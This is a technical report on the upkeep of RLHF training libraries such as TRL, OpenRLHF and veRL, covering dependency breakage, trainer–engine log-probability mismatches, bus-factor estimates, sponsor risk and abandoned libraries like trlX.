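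More than a year later, the maintenance work was much the same. OpenRLHF 0.6.3 added support for vLLM 0.8.1 and fixed inconsistent vLLM performance when several GPUs shared one model. In August 2025, OpenRLHF 0.8.9 fixed the transfer of weights under PyTorch 2.7.1 and vLLM 0.10. It also added a correction for differences between vLLM and the trainer. This correction needed a version of vLLM newer than 0.10, so the developers told users to install a nightly build, an automatic snapshot of unfinished work.

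veRL's v0.8.0 notes show how quickly vLLM changes during the preparation of a single release. The developers patched the way vLLM 0.13 loads weights for one family of models and added code to translate an option for vLLM 0.13 and later. They moved their tests to vLLM 0.18.0, then raised the recommended version to 0.20.2. For SGLang, they adapted veRL to changes around `_launch_subprocesses`. The leading underscore is Python's convention for a private function, one that SGLang's developers may change without warning, and veRL calls it anyway.

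Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, call the resulting problem "version locking", meaning that each library's private method of loading weights works only with certain vLLM releases. Their remedy is a standard interface through which the trainer opens a connection, announces an update, sends the weights and closes the update. Developers can still write their own transfer code, but vLLM handles the preparation and clean-up that used to differ between versions. The SkyRL library uses the interface, and the Prime-RL team tested it for more than 100 training steps on a very large model. Access over HTTP still requires a setting meant for developers, and users of veRL and OpenRLHF will benefit only once those projects replace their own hooks.

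### Transformers 5

Hugging Face released Transformers 5.0.0, the library's first major version in five years, on 26 January 2026. Its changes had the potential to affect TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL.

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* contain both kinds of failure. The table gives some of the changes most likely to affect a training script:

| Change in Transformers 5 | Effect on a script that relied on the old behaviour | Failure |
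|---|---|---|
| `config.rope_theta`, a setting for how the model encodes word positions, moved | An attribute error | Loud |
| `load_in_4bit` and `load_in_8bit` removed | The script has to pass a configuration object instead | Loud |
| `apply_chat_template` returns a dictionary-like object, where it used to return bare token numbers | Code that expects a list usually fails soon afterwards | Usually loud |
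| Models load in the precision of the saved file, where the default used to be 32-bit | Weights may have lower precision during training | Silent |
| `report_to` defaults to "none" | Training metrics no longer go to a tracking service | Silent |

The change in precision can stop small updates from changing the model's weights. Developers often save models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step changes a weight of that size by 0.000001, a plausible amount in reinforcement learning, the result rounds back to the old value. Training software that keeps a separate 32-bit copy of the weights avoids this, as does a script that sets its precision explicitly. The logging change doesn't harm the model, but it removes the curves that might have revealed a problem.

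TRL is the library most closely tied to Transformers, since its trainers inherit the options of the Transformers trainer. Hugging Face removed several of those options without a deprecation period because few people used them. One of these options, `overwrite_output_dir`, appeared in example scripts. But Hugging Face maintains both packages, and in *Transformers v5* it promised to keep its models compatible with TRL and other fine-tuning tools.

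vLLM, the rollout engine, complicated the move to Transformers 5 for veRL and OpenRLHF. vLLM's *Upgrade to Transformers v5* (2026), opened on 27 March, two months after the release, lists the problems that still prevented vLLM from upgrading. Meanwhile, veRL's developers included Transformers 5.3.0 and vLLM 0.18.0 together in their test environment, although vLLM's release notes name Transformers 5 as the supported baseline only from 0.20.0.

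That vLLM release also made PyTorch 2.11 and CUDA 13.0 the defaults. An OpenRLHF user who upgrades vLLM to get a new model therefore also gets new versions of Transformers and PyTorch, both of which OpenRLHF's training code uses. If the run then fails or trains badly, the user has at least three possible causes to check.

### Runs that finish but train worse

In September 2025 a developer of prime-rl, Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning library, reported in the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* that upgrading to that version had made training worse. Nothing crashed, but the reward curve had deteriorated in a small training run that was part of the project's automated tests and took about six minutes on two consumer GPUs.

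The developer suspected the log-probabilities that vLLM returns with each answer. The trainer compares them with its own, so both programs need to calculate probabilities the same way. They may not, because vLLM adjusts the model's raw scores before it samples. It divides the scores by a temperature, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier. It may then discard the least likely tokens with top-k and top-p filters.

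If the model gives two possible tokens raw scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.881 without adjustment. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.982. If vLLM samples at that temperature but reports the unadjusted values, its log-probabilities are too low by 0.07 per token on average. The average for sampled tokens is always too low, so the error doesn't cancel out over a long answer.

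prime-rl had previously replaced part of vLLM's sampler so that it exported log-probabilities after temperature scaling. Version 0.10.2 seemed to make the patch unnecessary, but it exported the values after the top-k and top-p filters as well. The developer had already tried exporting them before the filters, with no effect on the reward. Another participant then pointed out that prime-rl's upgrade had implicitly changed the definition of "processed" log-probabilities. The developer ran a further test, this time exporting the values immediately after temperature scaling, and got the same poor curve.

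The cause was faulty code in prime-rl's trainer for loading checkpoints under PyTorch 2.8, and the reward recovered once the developer disabled that code. vLLM was not at fault, and the developer apologised for the false alarm. The forum's automated assistant had incorrectly called a change in log-probabilities the likely explanation in its first reply.

The suspicion was still reasonable, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the log-probabilities are off by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, over an answer of 500 tokens. The ratio between the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer is then wrong by a factor of

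$$\prod_{t=1}^{500} e^{0.01} = e^{500 \times 0.01} = e^{5} \approx 148.$$

If the log-probability of every token in a 500-token answer is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the errors add up to 5. A method that weights each answer by its whole-answer probability ratio, without adjusting for length, would then count that answer $e^5 \approx 148$ times too heavily or too lightly. If the errors had random signs, their sum would typically be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.22$, and the ratio would be off by a factor of only about 1.25. Standard PPO and GRPO compute a separate ratio for each token, so each ratio is off by a factor of about 1.01, well inside the 20% clipping range.

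Errors of 0.01 are realistic. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026) reports an average absolute difference of about 0.019 between trainer and engine for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. Making the trainer reuse the engine's choice of experts reduced the difference to 0.013. Because these are absolute values, they don't show how far the errors cancel, so putting 0.019 into the formula above can't establish that training must collapse.

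A later upgrade did damage training through log-probabilities, among other things. Pardinas and Kamalloo describe it in *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026), a post on Hugging Face's site. Their library, PipelineRL, moved from vLLM 0.8.5 to 0.18.1, across a substantial rewrite of the engine. Reward and several other measures soon departed from those of the old run, and it took four changes to bring them back:

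1. The new vLLM returned raw log-probabilities by default, whereas PipelineRL expected the values after temperature and filtering. Changing one setting removed the constant offset, but the training curves still differed.
2. The new version had different defaults for scheduling and for caching the beginnings of prompts. A cache can hold results computed with old weights after new ones have arrived, so the team turned both features off for the comparison.
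3. PipelineRL updates weights while answers are still in progress. The team made the new engine pause, load the weights and resume without clearing its stored state, as the old one had effectively done.
4. The trainer computed the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, and vLLM had to do the same. vLLM later added a setting for this, which appears in vLLM's notes for 0.26.0.

The post shows one run per configuration, so small differences between curves may be chance, but the first attempt on the new version was plainly worse than the rest. The prime-rl developer's suspicion would have been correct here but would have led to only one of the four fixes.

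Pardinas and Kamalloo also chose not to begin with importance sampling, the kind of correction that veRL's developers added in v0.6.0. A correction can hide a fault in the engine by compensating for it, which makes the curves harder to interpret. They recommend repairing the engine first and then correcting any remaining mismatch. Some mismatch always remains when the two programs use different precision or different GPU code, and veRL's *Rollout Correction* recommends its methods for these situations.

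Instead of relying on the reward to reveal a mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine, developers can do better by measuring the mismatch directly or removing it. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide for its reinforcement learning library, uses an error measure on which 1.0 is a perfect match and anything above 1.05 calls for investigation. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how a team checked every GPU operation in the forward pass until the trainer and engine gave bit-for-bit identical results. That guarantee covers only the operations they checked, so a new model or a faster routine would need the same checks.

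### How often updates break things

Even a small risk adds up when a library has many dependencies. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an RLHF library has six important dependencies, and each has an independent 5% chance per quarter of releasing something that breaks it. After two years, or eight quarters, the share of unpinned installations that still work is

$$0.95^{6 \times 8} = 0.95^{48} \approx 0.085,$$

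or about 8.5%. Independence is the least realistic assumption here. Transformers, PyTorch and vLLM often change together, and if all six dependencies always broke in the same quarters, the share would be $0.95^8$, about 66%. The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs the library, so it describes an abandoned project better than an active one.

The closest measured rates come from other programming languages. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Breaking changes in non-major updates, which semantic versioning is supposed to keep safe, affected about 12% of the packages that depended on others and 14% of their releases.

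*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) collects results from several such studies. In one, 11.6% of upgrades to outdated dependencies led to breaking changes. In another, which covered 8,086 Java packages, 2.30% of upgrades made the users' tests fail. The lower figure leaves out any damage the tests didn't check for.

These rates are per upgrade, so comparing them with the illustration requires an assumption about how often each dependency is upgraded. If each of the six were upgraded once a quarter, a rate of 2.3% would leave 33% of installations working after two years, and a rate of 11.6% would leave 0.3%. The illustration's invented rate of 5% lies between the two. New versions of vLLM and Transformers come out far more often than once a quarter, but many are small.

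Python may be worse than Java at catching breaking updates early. *BUMP* (2024), a collection of 571 breaking updates in Java projects, attributes 76% of the failures to compilation and test errors. A Java compiler reports a missing function before the program starts, but Python usually reports it only when execution reaches the line that calls it. In a training run, that could be the first attempt to save a checkpoint, hours after the start.

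There is less evidence on how often upgrades fail in Python. *Less is More?* (2023) examines configuration problems across PyPI, which had about 471,000 libraries in July 2023. *Decide* (2024) focuses on deep learning and reports that incompatible versions often prevent projects from building. Its main product is a searchable map of 2,376 pieces of information about version compatibility, taken from Stack Overflow. The need for such a map suggests that people find working combinations largely by trial and error, but it doesn't show how often an upgrade fails.

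A rate for machine-learning packages would also have to include silent failures. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier studies, concludes that machine-learning and data-science libraries have their own pattern of breaking changes, which general-purpose tools don't address. It cites evidence that changed defaults are the main cause of silent drift in data-science libraries. The review suggests running standard benchmarks before and after every upgrade, which prime-rl's six-minute test did on a small scale.

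### Pins, lock files and containers

Pinning the packages named in a requirements file prevents most of these failures, but the dependencies of those packages can still change. A lock file records the exact version of every installed package, including indirect dependencies, and would have kept `tensordict` at the right version for veRL's users. A container image stores the installed software itself, along with the CUDA libraries and most of the operating system.

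veRL's maintainers recommended an image for vLLM 0.8.3 whose name, `ngc-th2.6.0-cu126-vllm0.8.3-flashinfer0.2.2-cxx11abi0`, lists the versions of PyTorch, CUDA, vLLM and another package. Somebody who finds only the name in an old script could still attempt to rebuild the environment. NVIDIA's *Releases* page for its NeMo RL library does this more thoroughly, with a table of component versions, some identified down to the commit, and instructions for building the container.

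A container protects against software updates only to the extent that users leave its packages unchanged. OpenRLHF's installation guide from mid-2025, preserved on OpenRLHF's page at Socket, starts from a fixed NVIDIA container, but the user then uninstalls four of its packages and installs the newest OpenRLHF. Two people who follow these steps a month apart can get different software in the same container. The guide also lets users choose between vLLM 0.10.0 and the newest vLLM, and only the first option is repeatable.

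Pinned versions can also conflict with each other. Red Hat's *requirements pipeline fails with builder v15 (vllm 0.8.4 mismatch)* records a build that failed because one requirement called for vLLM 0.8.4 and another for 0.8.5. *BUMP* claims to be the first study to report update failures caused by dependency rules and locking practices. Such failures are at least easy to notice, and a one-line edit often fixes them.

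A lock file only lists packages to download, so it can't restore one that has disappeared from the server. Nightly builds are especially risky, because the command that OpenRLHF's developers gave for 0.8.9 fetches a different vLLM whenever someone publishes a new one. Container images can disappear too, and the availability of the veRL image above depends on the `hiyouga` account that owns it. A laboratory that expects to need an environment again should keep its own copy of the image, which may take up many gigabytes.

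Containers don't include the GPU or its driver, the program the operating system uses to control it. Drivers generally support older CUDA versions, so an old image can run for years on the machine it was built for, even after driver updates. Moving the image to a new GPU is harder. The veRL image uses CUDA 12.6, but NVIDIA added support for Blackwell GPUs in 12.8. The GB200 also has an Arm processor, which can't directly run software compiled for Intel or AMD processors. New software can also be a problem on older setups. Since vLLM 0.20.0, a default installation fetches a build for CUDA 13.0, and vLLM's maintainers advise people who still have CUDA 12.9 to request a different build.

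A frozen environment also keeps its security flaws. vLLM 0.20.0 fixed a vulnerability in the code that downloads files from URLs, but an environment pinned to 0.8.3 doesn't get that fix. This matters a good deal on a server that other people can reach, but little on an isolated machine that reruns one experiment.

Newer models can require library versions that an archived environment lacks. According to the *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for LMMs Engine, another training library, Qwen3.5 needs Transformers 5.3.0 or later, while LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and several text-diffusion models need a version below 5, so no single environment can train both groups. A researcher who has preserved a working PPO setup from 2024 can rerun the old experiment in it, but would have to move the code to current versions to apply the same method to Qwen3.5.

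## How many people the libraries depend on

Updating a PPO setup from 2024 to run on current software requires someone who understands the training code. Making the update available to other users also requires someone who can merge it and publish a release. TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL each seem to have few such people, though the number depends heavily on what one counts.

Programmers worried about software projects depending on one person long before they had a way to measure the risk. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted an imaginary report of Guido van Rossum's death to the Python mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum, its creator. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) retell the episode in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* and propose a way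 to calculate the risk.

### Calculating a bus factor

Calculating a bus factor requires deciding how much knowledge a project can lose before it is in serious trouble, and how to tell who understands which part of the code. Avelino and colleagues assume that a project is in trouble once more than half of its source files have no remaining author. They define an author as anyone who could maintain the file, whether or not that person created it.

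They score each developer's claim to each file with a formula, the degree of authorship, whose weights come from earlier experiments on other software:

$$\text{DOA} = 3.293 + 1.098\,FA + 0.164\,DL - 0.321\,\ln(1 + AC).$$

$FA$ is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. $DL$ is the number of changes the developer made to it, and $AC$ is the number of changes everybody else made. Creating a file therefore counts as much as nearly seven later changes. A developer is an author if the score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file.

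Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it 5 times, Ben changes it 12 times and Cleo changes it once. Ana scores 4.36, Ben 4.64 and Cleo 2.53, so only Ana and Ben count as authors.

The program then removes the person who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats until fewer than half do. The bus factor is the number of people removed. For example, in a library of ten files, Ana might be the only author of four, Ben of one and Cleo of three, with Ana and Ben sharing the other two. Removing Ana leaves six files with an author, and removing Ben as well leaves three, so the bus factor is two. This method is quick, but it can miss a smaller group whose removal would also leave fewer than half the files with an author, so the result is sometimes too high.

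Which files are included can affect a bus factor more than which formula is used. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac computers, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of installation recipes its users had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out. veRL's bus factor could similarly depend on whether its own recipes are included.

Duplicate identities also inflate the bus factor, because one person who commits from two email addresses looks like two people. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) measures this effect across 189.9 million projects, using a simpler definition of bus factor as the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits. Merging duplicates raised the share of projects that depend on one developer from 90% to 96%. Most of these projects were probably one person's work from the start,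 so the increase is more informative than either percentage.

Among 133 popular GitHub projects, Avelino and colleagues found a bus factor of 1 in 34% and of 2 in another 31%. Linux, without its hardware drivers, had the highest, at 57. When they asked the projects' developers about the results, the answers suggested that the method is better at identifying the main developers than at predicting the effect of losing them. Developers agreed at least partly with the list of main developers in 84% of the projects that gave a clear answer, but agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble in only 53%. In 21 of the 27 projects whose developers disagreed, they said somebody else could take over.

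Some developers also complained that the formula gave credit to people who had moved on. Someone who creates a file and never touches it again remains an author until one other person has made ten changes to it, assuming that creating the file doesn't count as a change. A Clojure developer remarked that even the original author reads old enough code almost as if for the first time.

The same weighting has a different effect in a library that is constantly redesigned. When veRL's developers replace their old training workers with new files, whoever creates the new files gets the large credit for first authorship, and knowledge of the old ones stops counting. This is partly realistic, since whoever writes a redesign understands it best. Churn can therefore concentrate knowledge in the few people who write the redesigns. Moving code into a new repository, as veRL's developers have done several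 times, can distort the result further, because whoever copied the files appears to have created them unless the commit history moves too.

Developers can now commit code that a language model wrote. The more they do so, the weaker a commit becomes as evidence that the person who submitted it could repair the code later. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how generated code affects estimates of expertise and of the bus factor. The problem is likely to reach these libraries too. In v0.8.0, veRL's developers added "agent instructions" and "skills" to the repository, apparently for AI coding assistants.

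### TRL's pull requests

Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, took a snapshot of Hugging Face's TRL repository in about August 2025. By then 404 accounts had opened 1,331 pull requests:

| Accounts | Requests opened | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| `qgallouedec` | 351 | 26% |
| `kashif` | 85 | 33% |
| `younesbelkada` | 67 | 38% |
| The next six | 166 | 50% |
| The six after those | 78 | 56% |
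| The other 389 | 584 | 100% |

Nine accounts opened half of the pull requests, so TRL's bus factor under the half-of-commits definition would be nine if pull requests stood in for commits. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) gives a project a bus factor of 1 when one author made 80% of its commits, and no TRL account comes near that share.

Nine is still not TRL's bus factor in the sense that matters to a user. The maintainers had merged only 794 of the requests, about 60%, and the snapshot doesn't break those down by author. The count also gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new trainer. It leaves out reviews, although someone who has reviewed most of the changes to a trainer may understand it better than any of the people who made them.

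The list can miss important people. Leandro von Werra started TRL and is the first of nine authors in its citation file, but none of the 15 busiest accounts has a name resembling his. A method that gives weight to creating files might rank him much higher, depending on how many of the files he created remain.

The totals also cover several years. In the twelve months before the snapshot, 270 accounts opened 887 requests, two thirds of the total. The snapshot doesn't list those accounts by name, so a leading account could have been inactive for a year and kept its rank. The snapshot therefore doesn't show how many of the nine were still contributing in 2025 or are contributing now.

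TRL's maintainers had a heavy workload. In those twelve months users opened about 17 pull requests and 15 issues a week, and the maintainers had to deal with them while adapting TRL to new versions of its dependencies. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), based partly on interviews with people who manage open-source software in companies, describes how projects stall when a few developers hold both the knowledge and the permissions, demand for support outgrows what they can provide, and they burn out. Nothing in the snapshot indicates that TRL had reached that point. Its average time to close a request was six days over the previous year, compared with nine over its whole history.

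A researcher who wants to use one method cares less about TRL as a whole than about how many people understand that method's trainer. The labels on TRL's issues show roughly which trainers get attention. GRPO had 101 labelled issues, supervised fine-tuning 46, PPO 22, Online DPO 6 and GKD 5. Nash-MD and XPO aren't among the common labels. These counts don't measure popularity, because new or faulty code attracts more reports. If the only person who understood the Nash-MD trainer left, fewer people would probably notice that it had stopped working, and the library's overall bus factor might not change.

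### Who publishes, merges and redesigns

It is easier to count the accounts that can publish a library than the people who understand its code. PyPI lets only certain accounts upload new versions of a package. In the August 2025 snapshot, three accounts could do so for TRL. The listing for OpenRLHF 0.8.8, which Hu and colleagues released that month, shows one such account.

If the owner of that one account lost access to it, the other members of OpenRLHF's GitHub organisation could still change the code, but `pip install openrlhf` would keep fetching the last version the owner had uploaded. PyPI's Trusted Publishing avoids this dependence by letting an automated process attached to the repository publish releases without anyone's personal password or token. According to PyPI's records, neither verl 0.9.1 nor OpenRLHF 0.11.2 used it. Both were uploaded with twine, a command-line tool that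 normally uses an account's credentials.

TRL's licence allows anybody to publish a modified copy under another name. People had done this twice by August 2025. `mod-trl` had 18 downloads a month and `trl-fpo` had 58, while TRL had 1.67 million. If TRL lost its publisher, others could legally release a copy, but scripts, tutorials and dependent packages all refer to the original name, and somebody would have to persuade their owners to switch.

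The other signs of concentration at OpenRLHF are indirect. Its 2024 paper has seven authors, but the paper on REINFORCE++, the project's own reinforcement learning algorithm, has only one, Jian Hu. According to OpenRLHF's package page, people who want to join the team can write to a single Gmail address or apply through GitHub. A larger group could still be doing the daily work, so this evidence isn't enough to estimate how many people the library depends on.

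veRL's records cover two moments about a year and a half apart. At the time of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / volcengine / verl issue stats*, in about January 2025, 16 accounts had opened 80 pull requests. Three of them, `PeterSH6`, `eric-haibin-lin` and `vermouth1992`, had opened 62. They were also the only accounts listed as maintainers. Two people had opened more than half of the requests, so by the simplest measure veRL then had a bus factor of two.

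Such a count can be a poor measure of what the project needs. In the same data, the `hiyouga` account had opened only one of 80 pull requests, but it owned the container image that veRL's maintainers later recommended for vLLM 0.8.3.

By v0.8.0, in mid-2026, the work was spread much more widely. veRL's release notes list roughly 365 pull requests and 84 first-time contributors, and the busiest account opened about 6% of the requests. `vermouth1992` has two small entries. `PeterSH6` and `eric-haibin-lin` have none, but release notes credit only the people who opened requests, so either of them could still have been reviewing code, planning releases or working on a related repository. Some of veRL's conference slides are still in a GitHub repository under `eric-haibin-lin`. Even so, veRL could produce a large release without new code from the two accounts that had once supplied most of it.

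veRL's maintainers have also divided up some of the reviewing. Two of the entries in v0.8.0 add a code reviewer and update the code owners for files related to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Code owners are people whom GitHub automatically asks to review changes to particular files. This can spread knowledge in a way that no tally of opened requests would reveal.

The large redesigns come from a smaller group. Four accounts wrote the six requests tagged BREAKING in v0.8.0: `wuxibin89` and `ETOgaosion` wrote two each, and `Begunner` and `SamitHuang` one each. `wuxibin89` opened 21 requests in all, the most of any account, including those that deprecated the old FSDP and Megatron workers, added the new trainer that uses TransferQueue, and merged two PPO configuration files. `yyyy2000` opened 18, but most of those concern tests, container images and documentation for Ascend chips, so they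 are less useful for understanding why a veRL script from 2025 no longer runs.

`wuxibin89` also opened all three pull requests in the release that reverted other people's changes. Two of those contributors resubmitted their fixes, and v0.8.0 includes both new versions. `wuxibin89` appears to decide what is ready for release, though the notes don't record who approved or merged each change.

The same handle appears in OpenRLHF's early changelogs, so one account has worked on two of the three libraries. The handle resembles the name of Xibin Wu, an author of both libraries' papers, but neither library's package page links the two. Whoever owns the account, the overlap weakens the assumption that if one library fails, the maintainers of the others independently have the same knowledge. The overlap may matter less to users of OpenRLHF than to users of veRL, because Hu and his collaborators reorganised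 OpenRLHF's source code in April 2025 and little of the early work may remain.

### Dependence on sponsors

A bus factor treats departures as separate events. People who work for the same company can all leave a project on the same day, because the company decides to stop paying for it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose three maintainers each have a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three go is $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. Now suppose they also share an employer with a 5% chance of dropping the project that year. The chance of losing all three becomes

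$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.008 \approx 5.8\%,$$

which is about seven times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the employer. Adding a fourth maintainer at the same company would hardly help.

Sponsorship can protect a project too. A developer of IPython, an interactive tool for Python programmers, told Avelino and colleagues that the main contributors were paid and that the project would hire replacements if they left. But the same survey includes PocketHub, an Android app that GitHub had developed. One GitHub employee was the author of 78% of its source files, and after GitHub stopped maintaining it, the repository became almost inactive.

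TRL's sponsor, Hugging Face, may change owners. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and keep supporting other makers' chips, and that users wouldn't need NVIDIA hardware.

The purchase has not gone through, and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect NVIDIA's competitors. Huang resigned the following month. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that the company would keep working for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's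 Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

Whether NVIDIA, as the new owner, keeps paying people to maintain a free library matters more for TRL than the promise of an open platform. NVIDIA has more money than Hugging Face and benefits when more people train models, but it needs TRL less because it has its own reinforcement learning library, NeMo RL. This is a reason to watch the deal, though it isn't evidence that NVIDIA plans to drop TRL. The effects would also reach OpenRLHF and veRL, because both load their models through Transformers, which Hugging Face also maintains.

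veRL began at ByteDance, which has practical reasons to keep it working. verl's package page says that ByteDance used the library to train Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and a preview version of Doubao-1.5-pro. In January 2026 the developers moved the repository from `volcengine`, an organisation on GitHub named after ByteDance's cloud business, to a new one called `verl-project`.

A neutral name makes it easier for other companies to invest in the code. The package page lists 32 organisations that have adopted veRL or contributed to it, including Alibaba's Qwen team, Microsoft Research and Amazon, but it doesn't separate contributors from users. The one-line announcement of the move doesn't mention any change in who controls the repository or who pays the maintainers, and the package page still ends with a description of ByteDance's Seed team and an invitation to apply for jobs there. If ByteDance switched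 to a different system for its own models, outsiders would see how much of the maintenance the other 31 organisations had been doing.

OpenRLHF has no comparable owner. Its package page asks for donations through Open Collective, a fundraising site, and thanks a company called Netmind.AI for lending GPUs for one feature. With no dominant sponsor, no single company can end the project by withdrawing, but there may also be nobody to pay for a replacement if a maintainer leaves. The page says the newest training option, Molt, is powered by Automodel, which appears to be NVIDIA's NeMo Automodel, software that veRL's developers also added as a training engine in v0.8.0. That would make Molt dependent on NVIDIA's software, but the page mentions no funding from NVIDIA.

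NVIDIA may therefore soon own TRL's sponsor. Each of the other two libraries has an option that uses NVIDIA software, and nearly all users run the three libraries on NVIDIA GPUs. veRL is the best protected against a change in NVIDIA's priorities because it also runs on AMD and Ascend hardware, and dozens of the changes in v0.8.0 were for Ascend.

### Whether users would take over

The developers who told Avelino's team that somebody else would step in had a reasonable argument. Anyone may copy open-source code, and the more people depend on a library, the more of them have a reason to repair it. Two larger studies measured how often somebody does step in.

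*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou et al., 2019) applied the authorship method to 1,932 popular GitHub projects, year by year. It counted a developer as gone if their last commit was at least a year before the project's latest. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo et al., 2024) repeated the analysis on a much broader set of GitHub projects, including any with at least 20 stars, 10 contributors and two years of history.

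| | Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | Nourry and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Of those, attracted a new key developer | 41% | 27% |
| Recoveries that relied on one new developer | 86% | 96% |

The popular projects lost their key developers less often and recovered more often, as one would expect if widely used projects attract successors. Without further evidence, the gap between 16% and 90% can't be attributed to popularity alone, because the studies also use different filters and cover different years. Some of the departures also weren't final. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year rule, they found it would have wrongly counted 18% of developers as gone at some point before they returned.

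The best direct evidence comes from a survey by Avelino and colleagues, who wrote to the new key developers of the recovered projects and received 33 replies. Of those who explained their motives, 53% said they had stepped in because they were using the software. Most recoveries (64%) came within a year of the loss. In 48% of the recovered projects, at least one of the new key developers had made no commits before the old ones left, so a successor need not come from the existing team. The survey covers only projects that found successors, so it can't show how many users of other projects considered taking over and decided against it.

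The successors' difficulties also occur in TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL. The most common was lack of time, followed by lack of access to the main repository, which absent owners couldn't or didn't grant. The third was keeping old code working while changing the software. A project can guard against the access problem by giving several people the right to merge and publish in advance. TRL, which had three publishing accounts in 2025, was better prepared in this respect than OpenRLHF, which had one.

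The two studies disagree about which projects recover. In the 2019 sample, projects that recovered were younger when they lost their key developers than projects that didn't, and had fewer contributors (a median of 32, against 47). Nourry and colleagues found that recovered projects were older and had more contributors, and suggest that older projects have had time to build a community. The evidence that users become successors is therefore fairly good, but having many contributors doesn't reliably predict that one of them will take over.

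Outside the 15 busiest accounts on TRL's own list, contributors had opened an average of 1.5 pull requests each. Someone who has fixed one bug in `DPOTrainer` has shown goodwill and some skill, but is far from able to maintain the library. The veRL account `0oshowero0` is a more encouraging case. By January 2025 it had reported two issues and opened at most one pull request, based on Ecosyste.ms counts. It contributed three changes to v0.8.0, two of them to the new trainer built around TransferQueue.

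Taking over one of these libraries is also harder than taking over most of the projects in the two studies. A maintainer has to test changes on several GPUs, which is why OpenRLHF's page mentions a loan of hardware. A company whose PPO runs stop working can either repair its current library or switch to another. If switching takes less work, the library won't gain a new maintainer just because many people use it. But users of a method that only one library supports can't switch without rewriting the method.

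A library with few users may have nobody to take over when its maintainer leaves. In an interview for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats*, an AI engineer described a deep-learning annotation tool whose developer graduated and stopped maintaining it. Eventually the tool would install only with the dependency versions on a list that the engineer happened to have saved on a personal computer.

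## Libraries that stopped, and what became of their methods

trlX and RL4LMs, two of the better-known early RLHF libraries, stopped receiving commits without any announcement, while users kept reporting problems. NVIDIA published a notice that it was ending work on NeMo-Aligner, and Meta's PyTorch team did the same for torchtune. Each said that a replacement existed or was on its way.

All four libraries offered PPO, which TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL still have. Three of them also carried a rarer method: ILQL in trlX, NLPO in RL4LMs and SteerLM in NeMo-Aligner. These three methods are a harder test of whether published code keeps a method usable, because few other libraries offered them.

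### trlX and RL4LMs: no notice and no successor

CarperAI, a research group, started trlX in 2022 and credited Leandro von Werra's TRL as its inspiration. trlX could train models of up to 20 billion parameters with one set of trainers and larger ones with NVIDIA's NeMo software. Its last numbered release, 0.7.0, came out in 2023, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last push of code to 8 January 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* records 57 contributors over the project's life and then a full year without a commit. Ecosyste.ms' *CarperAI / trlx issue stats* lists five maintainers, none active. The README doesn't mention that work has stopped.

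ILQL, or Implicit Language Q-Learning, learns from a fixed collection of texts with scores attached. Like DPO, it generates no answers during training, but it accepts any numerical reward, whereas DPO needs pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model has extra output layers that estimate the advantage $A(h,a)$ of writing token $a$ after the text $h$. During generation, these estimates adjust the probabilities of the original model $\pi_0$:

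$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta A(h,a)}.$$

Here a larger $\beta$ means a stronger adjustment. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are −0.5 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64, so the token that was less likely is now more likely.

ILQL is awkward to move to another library because its models need extra layers and a special sampling rule for each token they generate. trlX's developers wrote a separate model class to handle this. A model trained with DPO, by contrast, has the same layers as the one it started from, so vLLM can run it like any other.

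The developers were still improving ILQL when the library stopped. On 22 February 2023, Matiana, reciprocated and colleagues (2023) archived the release that first connected ILQL to NeMo. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, version 0.6.0 extended ILQL to another family of models and added tests, and version 0.7.0 fixed two indexing errors in the ILQL code.

TRL did not adopt ILQL, since it is not among the 16 trainers in the documentation published after v1.0. A smaller reinforcement learning library or a private copy may still contain a version. In the year without commits, users made 26 copies of trlX on GitHub and opened seven issues, none of which received a comment. Those figures show continued interest in trlX but don't measure use of ILQL.

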